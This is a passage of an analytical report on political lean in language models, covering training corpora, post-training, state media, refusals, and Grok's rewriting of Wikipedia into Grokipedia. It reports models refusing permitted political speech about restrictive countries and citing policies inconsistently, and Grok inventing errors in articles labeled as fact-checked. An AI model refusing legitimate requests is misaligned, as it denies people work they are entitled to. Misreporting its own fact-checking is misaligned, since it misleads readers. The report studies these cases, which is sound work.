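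Political content in the facts can't easily explain this lean. It made up about 2 percent of one set and less than 1 percent of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also checked whether certain phrases happened to be common in both true and left-leaning statements. A simple model that looks only at three-word sequences showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, but its results didn't clearly match on the other three sets. Most of the effect remains unexplained.

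The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the left is right more often. The reward models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but they favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty, and many of these questions depend on values. The models may have learned in pretraining to associate factual writing with one side. GPT-3.5, which wrote all the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues warn that text written by AI can introduce biases of this kind. They didn't train any chatbot with their reward models.

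Phan and colleagues take the finding as a reason to correct models after training, since even training for truth can introduce a political lean. That is fair, but it also means that making a model more truthful may not make it neutral, so developers need to test for each separately after every round of training.

### New knowledge or a new tone

Much of this evidence suggests that post-training changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues' best model answered as well on topics absent from its training examples, such as charter schools and nuclear energy, as on topics the examples covered, so it must have learned the arguments on the new topics in pretraining. In Phan and colleagues' method, only the judge receives the left-wing and right-wing references. The model in training receives a score, which can push it away from a left-leaning answer but doesn't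 identify the argument that the answer left out.

The formula for reinforcement learning shows the same limit. No reward can raise the probability of an argument that the model would never write, because that probability is zero. The factor of 148 that turned 40 percent into 99 percent would raise a one-in-a-million argument to only about 148 in a million. Reweighting a corpus likewise fails when a group is missing, because both methods multiply what is already there.

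Defenders of correcting the model after training can reply that the major American political positions are far from absent in the training data. Even a corpus whose partisan news comes mostly from left-leaning outlets contains many conservative arguments, and a model that argues them badly may only need further training to argue them better. This reply is much weaker for the views of a small religious party, or for a dispute in a country whose newspapers hardly appear in the corpus.

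Post-training can add knowledge if its examples contain it. Slocum and colleagues taught a finished chatbot new but false claims this way. A developer could do the same with accurate accounts of a neglected viewpoint, but would first have to find them, as it would to include them in the original training data.

The companies' tests mostly miss this problem. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, points out that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead measures how ChatGPT behaves, for instance whether it acts as if it had political opinions. A model could avoid most of the five faults and still present one side's case weakly. Anthropic states a more demanding aim, that Claude should pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. But an AI grades the answers, and if the grader's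 own training data lacks a side's best argument, it may not detect that the argument is missing from the answer.

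## How far a model's lean follows its training text

Post-training can move a model's lean, but that doesn't show where the lean came from. If models absorb it from the corpus, there is a case for changing the corpus. Developers could write better example answers instead if post-training introduces it. There is evidence for both explanations, mostly from open models, whose training data outsiders can inspect, and from experiments in which researchers changed only the training text.

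### What the training sets contain

Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their corpora hardly overlap, so a shared source couldn't explain a shared lean. They randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and about 200,000 from most of the other sets. They left out collections of code and mathematics, and non-English documents.

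Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider loaded words such as "death tax", the positions a text supports, and what it leaves out. If only one model chose neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one chose left and the other chose right, the document got Gemma's label.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
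|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, filtered collection | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, the Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text is rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but far more lopsided. Left-leaning documents also focus more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones on taxation, Christianity, gun laws and net neutrality. Including equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would therefore not guarantee equal coverage of each issue.

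The labels are imperfect. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the two models together correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and often labeled the rest neutral. Classifiers that lean left might well make this mistake, but the test can't show that this is the reason. The lower rate for left-leaning articles suggests the true ratios could be higher than those in the table.

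The labels could also be wrong in the other direction. Most web pages aren't political, so even a low error rate among neutral pages could produce many false labels, as it does with filters. But if one neutral page in a hundred were wrongly labeled left and none were wrongly labeled right, correcting for this would still leave about 1.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main corpus, down from 1.77.

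Ceron and colleagues' count by news outlet also shows a left lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80 and 86 percent of the traceable documents, depending on the corpus. However, 74 of the 94 outlets they used count as left-leaning, so left-leaning outlets would supply 79 percent even if every outlet contributed the same amount of text. The imbalance in news may therefore reflect which large outlets exist more than how developers choose among them.

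### Testing the correlation

Ceron and colleagues compared the training data with the models on eight policy issues. They gave the models 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, including one calling for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They used six wordings of each statement, paired each wording with twelve different instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They scored a model's stance on each issue from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour).

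For the training data, GPT-5.4 mini marked which documents supported or opposed each policy. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the stance of the data is

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*).

In RefinedWeb, 2,044 of the sampled documents supported "liberal society", which covers civil rights and gender equality, and 641 opposed it, giving a stance of 0.52. The labels involve some judgement, since two people who labelled 200 documents agreed only moderately on average, and least on budget cuts.

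Across seven pairings of a model with a training set, the stances of model and data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3's base model correlated with its main corpus at 0.92, and the version further trained on example dialogues correlated with those dialogues at 0.96. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia often failed to give a valid answer. Ceron and colleagues conclude that models closely reflect the political content of their data and that the match already exists after pretraining, though they note that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

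Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so even Falcon's 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve stages of a single model, OLMo 3.

The choice of issues creates a bigger difficulty. The left tends to support four of the eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, and to oppose the other four, such as tighter limits on migration. All the training sets leaned left on all eight. A model that took the left-leaning side of every issue with equal force would have a stance of +1 on four issues and −1 on the other four. It might have learned this leaning from its example dialogues or from anything else. The counts that Ceron and colleagues publish imply that this model would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than the figure for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb.

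A high correlation may therefore show only that the data and the model lean the same way overall. A stricter test would be whether models lean furthest left on the same issues as their corpora. One result hints that they might. Most of the models had hardly any stance on law and order, and Ceron and colleagues describe that issue as the weakest in the corpora too. But by the researchers' own counts, RefinedWeb and the Pile were even closer to balance on migration.

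The corpora also resemble one another too closely for the correlation to identify which one a model learned from. Their stances on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.96, and RefinedWeb and the Pile reached 0.997. If a model's correlation with one corpus is *a*, and that corpus's correlation with a second is *b*, the model's correlation with the second must lie in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

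Since *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.997, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. That is about as high as its correlation with its own corpus, even though it didn't train on the Pile.

The developers of these corpora selected and filtered text in different ways, yet the corpora lean in the same political direction on every issue and differ only in how strongly. Ordinary curation evidently doesn't remove a lean, though it didn't obviously add one either. Gururangan and colleagues found that quality filters can favour newspapers from Democratic counties, but OLMo 3's more heavily curated corpora are less lopsided than RefinedWeb and the Pile. The filtering may not be the reason, because their sources also differ.

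OLMo 2's main corpus had about 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and its example dialogues had almost twelve. Both ratios are far lower for its successor, OLMo 3, so OLMo 3 should lean less if a model's lean follows the proportions in its data. Ceron and colleagues report very similar patterns for the two models but don't test whether the lean became smaller. The OLMo 2 model they used was also nearly twice as large as the OLMo 3 model.

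### Six partisan corpora

Researchers can show that text causes a lean only by changing the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and the discussion site Reddit, making six corpora of similar size. They removed hateful posts because they wanted to study the effect of respectable partisan text. They then continued pretraining each model on each corpus separately, so the resulting versions of each model differed only in their most recent training text.

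The researchers measured the results with the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to +10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each proposition followed by "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose" in the gap.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The most striking shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes. When the researchers divided each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the later text usually left models further from the centre.

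Feng and colleagues also found that partisan text affected models' judgement of facts as well as their opinions. They trained five versions of RoBERTa to recognise false political claims. One was the original model, and the other four had first been trained on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. The left-leaning versions were stricter with falsehoods from right-leaning media and more lenient with falsehoods from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. For example, the left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan, which the right-leaning ones rejected. A false claim by Trump about record crime had the opposite result.

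The original model scored 88.8 percent overall, and the partisan versions scored between 86.0 and 88.6 percent. Combining the partisan versions into an ensemble raised the score to 90.9 percent and also improved results on two tests of recognising hate speech. The researchers suggest that the versions made up for one another's blind spots. That is plausible, but combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, and the researchers compared the ensemble only with single models. Comparing it with an ensemble of equally many centrist versions would have shown how much the political variety contributed.

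The experiment shows that partisan text can give a model a lean, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots got their lean from the original corpus. The partisan text came at the end of training, so no later text could offset it. Both models were also tiny by current standards, and neither went through post-training.

Much of the later work on partisan text has measured training data without changing it. Ceron and colleagues mention a 2026 study of political bias in C4 by Jaebeom You and colleagues. They also mention a 2025 study by Shanshan Xu and colleagues on 32 United States Supreme Court cases, which found a strong correlation between models' views and their training documents. A newer experiment changes the text and then adds post-training, but it concerns government propaganda, not the two sides of American politics.

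### State media in the corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, most of them about China. The researchers searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched the wording of Chinese state media. Their comparison texts were newspaper articles that China's propaganda authorities had scripted and articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders and political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

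Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, which had apparently copied the wording. A developer who blocked the official outlets would miss most of this text, and a label giving the web address wouldn't reveal its origin. In *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, suggests that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Developers could correct the corpus this way without deciding whether the narrative is true.

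To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on news scripted by the government, another on unscripted state-controlled news from similar dates and on similar topics, and a third on a random selection of other Chinese web pages. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. They asked each one 144 questions about China and compared its answers with those of the same model without the extra Chinese text.

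All three kinds of text made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was weaker in other languages and, among these, strongest in those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

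Here a lean from pretraining survived ordinary post-training. Feng and colleagues hadn't tested whether it would. But the post-training was in English and didn't target political answers, so the result doesn't show that a deliberate correction would fail. The model had also been trained on very little Chinese before, so there was little other Chinese text to offset the scripted articles.

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for traces of the same effect. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and showed them in pairs to nine research assistants. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. Across 37 countries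 that are each home to most speakers of their national language, the models also tended to describe the government more favourably in that language when the country's press was less free. The team has since repeated several of these studies on newer models, with similar results.

The comparisons between languages are correlational. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even when they aren't following a script, and post-training examples could also differ between the two languages. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and they base their conclusion on all six together. The Associated Press reports that they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. The same mechanism may be stronger in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection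 of 118 million articles from state media, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, found a related pattern in its July 2026 study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, but couldn't trace the cause. It tested ten models from six companies on tasks that included writing protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, including Thailand, China and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Chile, Japan and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

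The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so the refusals extended the effect of foreign laws to a user outside those countries' reach, rather than following the law where the user lived.

The board lists biased training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but says it can't tell them apart. The models' explanations don't help, because some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles.

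Some of the results look more like caution than absorbed propaganda. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, they often cited the legal risk or the danger, and didn't praise the government. When they advised against supporting such a government, they tended to cite human rights. This behaviour could come from post-training that rewards avoiding harm, or from pretraining on news reports about people jailed for insulting the king of Thailand. The study therefore shows that models treat governments differently, but gives no reason to prefer one remedy over another.

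### Base models near the centre

The main evidence that post-training causes the lean comes from comparing models before and after it. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, ten times each. Most questionnaires placed most of the chatbots left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, their average was −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored very close to the centre. If the corpus caused the lean, one would expect the base models to show it too.

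Rozado calls this result inconclusive, because the base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from scores produced by picking answers at random. On average, 42 percent of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11 percent for the chatbots. The program that sorted responses into the permitted answers matched Rozado's own reading 93 percent of the time for the chatbots, but only 56 percent of the time for the base models.

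Random answers pull a score towards the centre. If a share *q* of a model's answers is arbitrary and averages out to zero, then

measured lean = (1 − *q*) × true lean.

A base model with the chatbots' economic lean of −3.69 would score only −0.37 if nine in ten of its answers were arbitrary. A score near zero can therefore come from noise, as well as from moderate views or strong views that cancel out. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that noise explains why very small models score near the centre.

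A later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), added three methods that let models write freely. The first compared the models' wording with phrases typical of each party's speeches in Congress. The second classified the political leaning of the policies they recommended, and the third measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. The base models leaned left on all three, though much less than the chatbots did. They still scored at the centre on the questionnaires.

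This removes much of the conflict with Ceron and colleagues, whose base models also mostly took the left-leaning side, but weakly. Their lean may look weaker than it is, since Rozado notes that incoherent text can blunt these measures too. The comparison with Congress also has a problem, because typical Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than typical Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

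### How a mild lean becomes a strong one

The findings are consistent with each other if the corpus sets the direction of the lean and post-training determines much of its strength. In OLMo 3's main corpus, 64 percent of the documents with a political side are left-leaning. A base model that matched this mixture would take the left-leaning side 64 percent of the time and the right-leaning side the rest, so on average it would look only mildly left-leaning.

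A chatbot, by contrast, has to answer in one fairly consistent voice. Post-training that teaches consistency makes likely answers more likely, even if it has no political content. Suppose it cubes the odds of each answer. Odds of 1.77 to 1 would become about 5.5 to 1, and the model would take the left-leaning side 85 percent of the time. Rozado suggested in 2024 that a lean from pretraining might emerge only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning were politically neutral.

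But in OLMo 3's post-training data, 86 percent of the example dialogues with a political side are left-leaning, so a model that simply imitated them would have almost the same lean. We therefore can't tell from the finished chatbot's lean whether it came from pretraining or post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that the dialogues took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, so post-training could have strengthened the lean. Their correlations don't show how much of the strengthening it caused.

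*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias, such as in judging whose military action was justified, enters models in post-training rather than pretraining, and that the language of the prompt can amplify it. Waight and colleagues showed in an experiment that added text is enough to create a lean. Both can be true, because added text may not be the main cause of bias in commercial chatbots. The cause may also differ between topics. A model may learn a government's slogans in pretraining and its own way of refusing in post-training.

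Researchers could separate the effects of the pretraining corpus and post-training with four models. They would pretrain one base model from scratch on a left-leaning corpus and another on a balanced corpus, then make two copies of each. They would fine-tune one copy of each on left-leaning example dialogues and the other on balanced ones. The finished models would differ mainly according to their pretraining if the corpus matters most, or according to their dialogues if post-training does. None of the studies described here uses this design.

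Even knowing how far a model's lean follows its training text wouldn't settle which remedy to use, because a lean can enter at one stage and developers can remove it at another. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about seven million tokens of right-leaning text, such as articles from *National Review* and AI-written answers, and its scores on political questionnaires moved to the right. A similar amount of left-leaning text moved them to the left. Both sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so correcting a lean that comes from the corpus doesn't require a new corpus.

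A developer who leaves the corpus alone can't rely on ordinary post-training to correct the model's lean, since the effect of the scripted Chinese news survived it. The developer has to correct political answers directly and test the correction in every language the chatbot supports. A developer who balances the corpus still has to check the example dialogues, which are the most lopsided of the texts Ceron and colleagues measured for OLMo 3 and by far the easiest to replace.

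## Whether AI rewriting removes a lean or replaces it

Lopsided example dialogues may be easy to replace, but someone has to write the new ones. Another model will almost certainly write the replacement for anything much longer than a set of dialogues, and that model has its own political lean.

The largest public test of what AI rewriting does to political text is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles by Grok. Musk offered it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokepedia". He said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). This resembles his plan for the training corpus on a smaller scale. But the studies described here compare Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's, and none trained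 a model on either.

Grok copied much of Wikipedia almost unchanged. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly every Grokipedia article in the first days after launch and found that 56 percent carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were copies too, including one on an Indian power station that kept a typo from Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. About a third of the Grokipedia versions were close to the originals, and two-thirds clearly differed.

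Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects most heavily. Of the 2,056 articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis matched to Wikipedia's list of controversial topics, 93 percent had no notice, compared with 44 percent of all articles. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which covers American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, reports that Grok largely kept the account of who did what to whom. It mainly changed the evaluative language, which became more moralising and dwelt more on conflict. A fact-checker is less likely to catch these changes in framing than changes to the events described.

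### Biographies that moved apart

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, 1,162 of them in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated how likely its author was to support conservatives and, separately, liberals. They defined an article's lean as the average probability of supporting conservatives minus the average probability of supporting liberals.

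In February, 89 percent of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Among Democratic biographies, 53 percent did, and the average change was only 0.001. The Democratic biographies had changed too, but they contained more language that the classifier rated as conservative and more that it rated as liberal, in almost equal amounts, so the two increases cancelled out in the average.

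The politicians' voting records help explain the pattern. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard score that runs from about −1 for the most liberal voting record to about +1 for the most conservative. In November, an article's lean rose by 0.210 per point of this score on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as steeply. The gap between the two fitted lines is

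change in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

A Republican with a score of 0.5 therefore moves right by 0.18, while a Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves left by 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. The second term of the formula supports them, but the first adds a rightward shift relative to Wikipedia for every politician, which is why the conservative in this example moves about four times as far as the liberal. Whether that shift introduces a bias or corrects one depends on whether Wikipedia already leaned left.

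Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't tell taking a position from describing one. An accurate biography of a conservative mentions conservative positions, and this alone could make Wikipedia's line slope upwards. In their example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Grokipedia introduces the same event with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost zero to almost one. "Pro-life" is the movement's name for itself, so the wording does favour one side. But it is also a fair description of DeWine, and few human readers would be certain of the author's politics after reading it.

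Length doesn't explain the result, because the ratio between the slopes hardly changed in comparisons of articles of similar length. Musk's campaign spending doesn't explain it either. Republicans moved right by 0.172 in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 and by 0.156 in comparable races where it had spent nothing, a difference that chance could easily explain.

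Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. A politician's name in a prompt could have the same effect as a partisan opening, because the people who write most about a politician are often supporters. If this explanation is right, other models might do the same, but nobody has yet asked another model to write the same biographies.

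Across all 98,013 matched biographies, most of which are not about American politicians, the average change in lean was 0.002. A developer who checked only the average lean of the rewritten corpus would find no problem, but a model trained on it would still learn to write about each side's politicians in a more partisan way.

### Four AI judges, including Grok

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world to see whether they favour the people they describe. Four models rated each article on a five-step scale, from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The table gives the share of articles that each model rated neutral.

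| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Together, the four judges found bias in 39 percent of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7 percent of their ratings of Wikipedia. The results varied much more between judges than between encyclopedias, so neither percentage means much by itself. The ranking is more reliable, because all four judges found more bias in Grokipedia. The judges worked from a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's policy, which might have helped Wikipedia. But when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings didn't change.

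Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia is the opposite of what a judge that favoured its own writing would give. But all four judges could still share a lean. Most leading models lean left, and a left-leaning judge may detect praise for a conservative more readily than praise for a liberal. Vlahos and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with those of human readers.

They also used experts' assessments of each politician's party to see which views went with favourable treatment. Wikipedia has a lean by this measure, which gives Musk's complaint some basis. Its articles were more favourable to politicians whose parties support equality for gay and transgender people, by 0.08 points on the scale for each standard deviation of support, and slightly more favourable to those whose parties welcome immigration. Economic views made no significant difference. Earlier work by Rozado, which Vlahos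 and colleagues cite, found that Wikipedia tends to describe right-of-centre public figures somewhat more negatively.

On Grokipedia, support for gay and transgender equality was associated with a rating 0.10 points lower, so the rewriting reversed that lean and left it about as strong. The rewriting also introduced an economic lean, with each standard deviation towards the economic right raising the rating by 0.22 points, more than any effect on Wikipedia. Politicians' views explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's, so if the judges are right, Grok replaced a weak lean with a stronger one.

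### The sources behind the articles

Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the news outlets cited in Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles by the politics of the outlets' audiences. Where the two versions of an article clearly differed, the outlets Grokipedia cited were further right on average, especially in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Many individual articles shifted left instead, and the outlets Grokipedia cited most were still predominantly left-leaning, which suggests that Grok shifted the balance of news sources without reversing it.

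Source reliability suffered more. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that, among articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7 percent of Grokipedia's versions cited at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.9 percent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

A test that uses Wikipedia's blacklist favours Wikipedia. Triedman also does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies, although the study was independent of it. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. The least reliable outlets made up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, though still only 0.03 percent. Most sources on both sites had no rating.

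Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert's *Epistemic Substitution* (2025, updated 2026) sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles by type of source. Academic sources made up about 2.7 times as large a share of citations on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. The share from think tanks and campaigning organisations was 2.7 times as large on Grokipedia, and the share from posts, personal blogs and other material by private individuals was 4.9 times as large. In articles on history and society, academic work made up 36 percent of citations in the average Wikipedia article and 14 percent in the average Grokipedia article.

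Triedman and Mantzarlis counted more academic websites among the sources Grokipedia cites most, which seems to contradict Mehdizadeh and colleagues' finding. But they sorted sources by website, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues looked at the cited work, so a historian's book counted as academic even when the link led to Google Books. The categories don't measure accuracy, and a think tank's report can be better than a journal article. But many think tanks exist to promote a political position, so relying on them more is another way a rewriter can take on a lean.

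### Better coverage, more errors

Grokipedia does some things well. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Wikipedia's article about him had no errors but highlighted trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. He thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and can bring balance to articles that lack it. Triedman and Mantzarlis point to a Canadian actress whose career Wikipedia covers in one long sentence of film titles, while Grokipedia gives a readable summary. DiResta and Robertson (2026) write in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that many of Grokipedia's articles are thorough and well structured.

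Musk wanted his rewritten corpus to add missing information and delete errors. In two Grokipedia articles, Grok added information but also introduced errors. Adair counted 32 in the 5,600-word article about him, or one for every 175 words. Seven were made up, including an award he never won. The second article merged his life with that of a baseball manager of the same name. These articles can't give an error rate for the whole site, but Adair was unusually well placed to spot the mistakes, and both articles carried a label stating that Grok had checked the facts.

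Readers can propose corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Decisions typically took about three minutes at first, but DiResta and Robertson found that they stopped around 24 April 2026. In their sample of 34,519 pages, 13,002 suggestions were still awaiting a decision in August. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX did not mention that the company had gone public in June. Updates resumed in late September, and CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that Grok was again rechecking articles and processing readers' suggestions.

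An encyclopedia can recover from such a halt, but a model trained on a rewritten corpus keeps any errors it learned there, even if someone later corrects the corpus.

### Why a rewriter passes on its lean

Many wordings can report the same facts, and a model chooses among them by habits it learned in its own training. An instruction to be neutral helps only where the model detects a slant. It tends to treat phrases that were common in its training text as ordinary, so it may well be worst at detecting its own slant.

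*Seeing Like an AI* (Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. In the first task, the models had to tell biased edits from neutral ones. They were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some models labeled too many edits as biased and others too few, which suggests they applied different standards of neutrality.

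The models did better at rewriting biased sentences. They removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also changed much that the editors had left alone. Crowdworkers nevertheless preferred the models' versions, judging them more neutral and more fluent than the editors'. Newer models are probably better at both tasks. Unnecessary changes are still a concern for anyone who plans to rewrite a corpus, because each one replaces the author's habits with the rewriter's.

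A simple formula shows when this matters. Suppose a document has lean *s*, the rewriter's own text on the subject would have lean *b*, and the rewriter replaces a share *k* of the document's framing with its own. The lean of the new version is

(1 − *k*)*s* + *kb*.

A rewriter with a mild left lean of −0.2 that replaces half of the framing would improve a strongly left-leaning document, moving it from −0.4 to −0.3, but would move a neutral document from 0 to −0.1. Each further round of rewriting would bring every document closer to −0.2. A biased rewriter can therefore help documents that are more slanted than it is and harm the rest.

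xAI appears to have done nearly the opposite. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had concentrated its rewriting on those of the highest quality by Wikipedia's standards, while it mostly adapted short and unfinished ones directly. High quality isn't the same as neutrality. But Greenstein and Zhu found that the most heavily revised Wikipedia articles were about as unbiased as Britannica's, so the best articles probably had the least to gain.

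The biographies suggest that a single number for *b* is too simple. If Grok writes about both conservatives and liberals as their own supporters would, *b* changes with the subject, and rewriting pushes the two groups of articles apart. Correcting for one overall lean wouldn't fix that.

### Training on text that models wrote

Text written by one model often ends up in another's training data. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March 2026 in which AI systems' answers cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times and Wikipedia roughly 25 million times. These citations show that Grokipedia's text is already circulating, though a citation isn't itself training data. Crawlers can collect both the articles and the answers based on them.

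Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on its own text, with each new version writing the next training set. GPT-2 tended to continue political text in a right-leaning way, and the tendency grew over the rounds. The researchers distinguish this from model collapse, in which a model that keeps training on its own output produces worse and more uniform text; a lean can grow even while the writing stays good.

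Next-word prediction alone would reproduce the same majority in each round, so the lean grows only if something also favours the more likely wording. If each model raised the odds of the majority wording to the power of 1.5, a 70 percent majority would become 78 percent in the first round, 87 in the second and 95 in the third.

If half of the training text in every round is the original human text, the majority in the training text rises much more slowly under the same sharpening and levels off at about 79 percent. Wang and colleagues found that keeping some of the original text in each round limited the growth, as did adding each new set to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. A developer who rewrites a corpus would be wise to keep the originals.

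Grokipedia already uses Grok's output as a source on a small scale. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations of conversations between X users and the chatbot. One supports a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and links to a chat in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok also edits its own articles. Its automated accounts made 57.8 percent of the edit requests that DiResta and Robertson examined.

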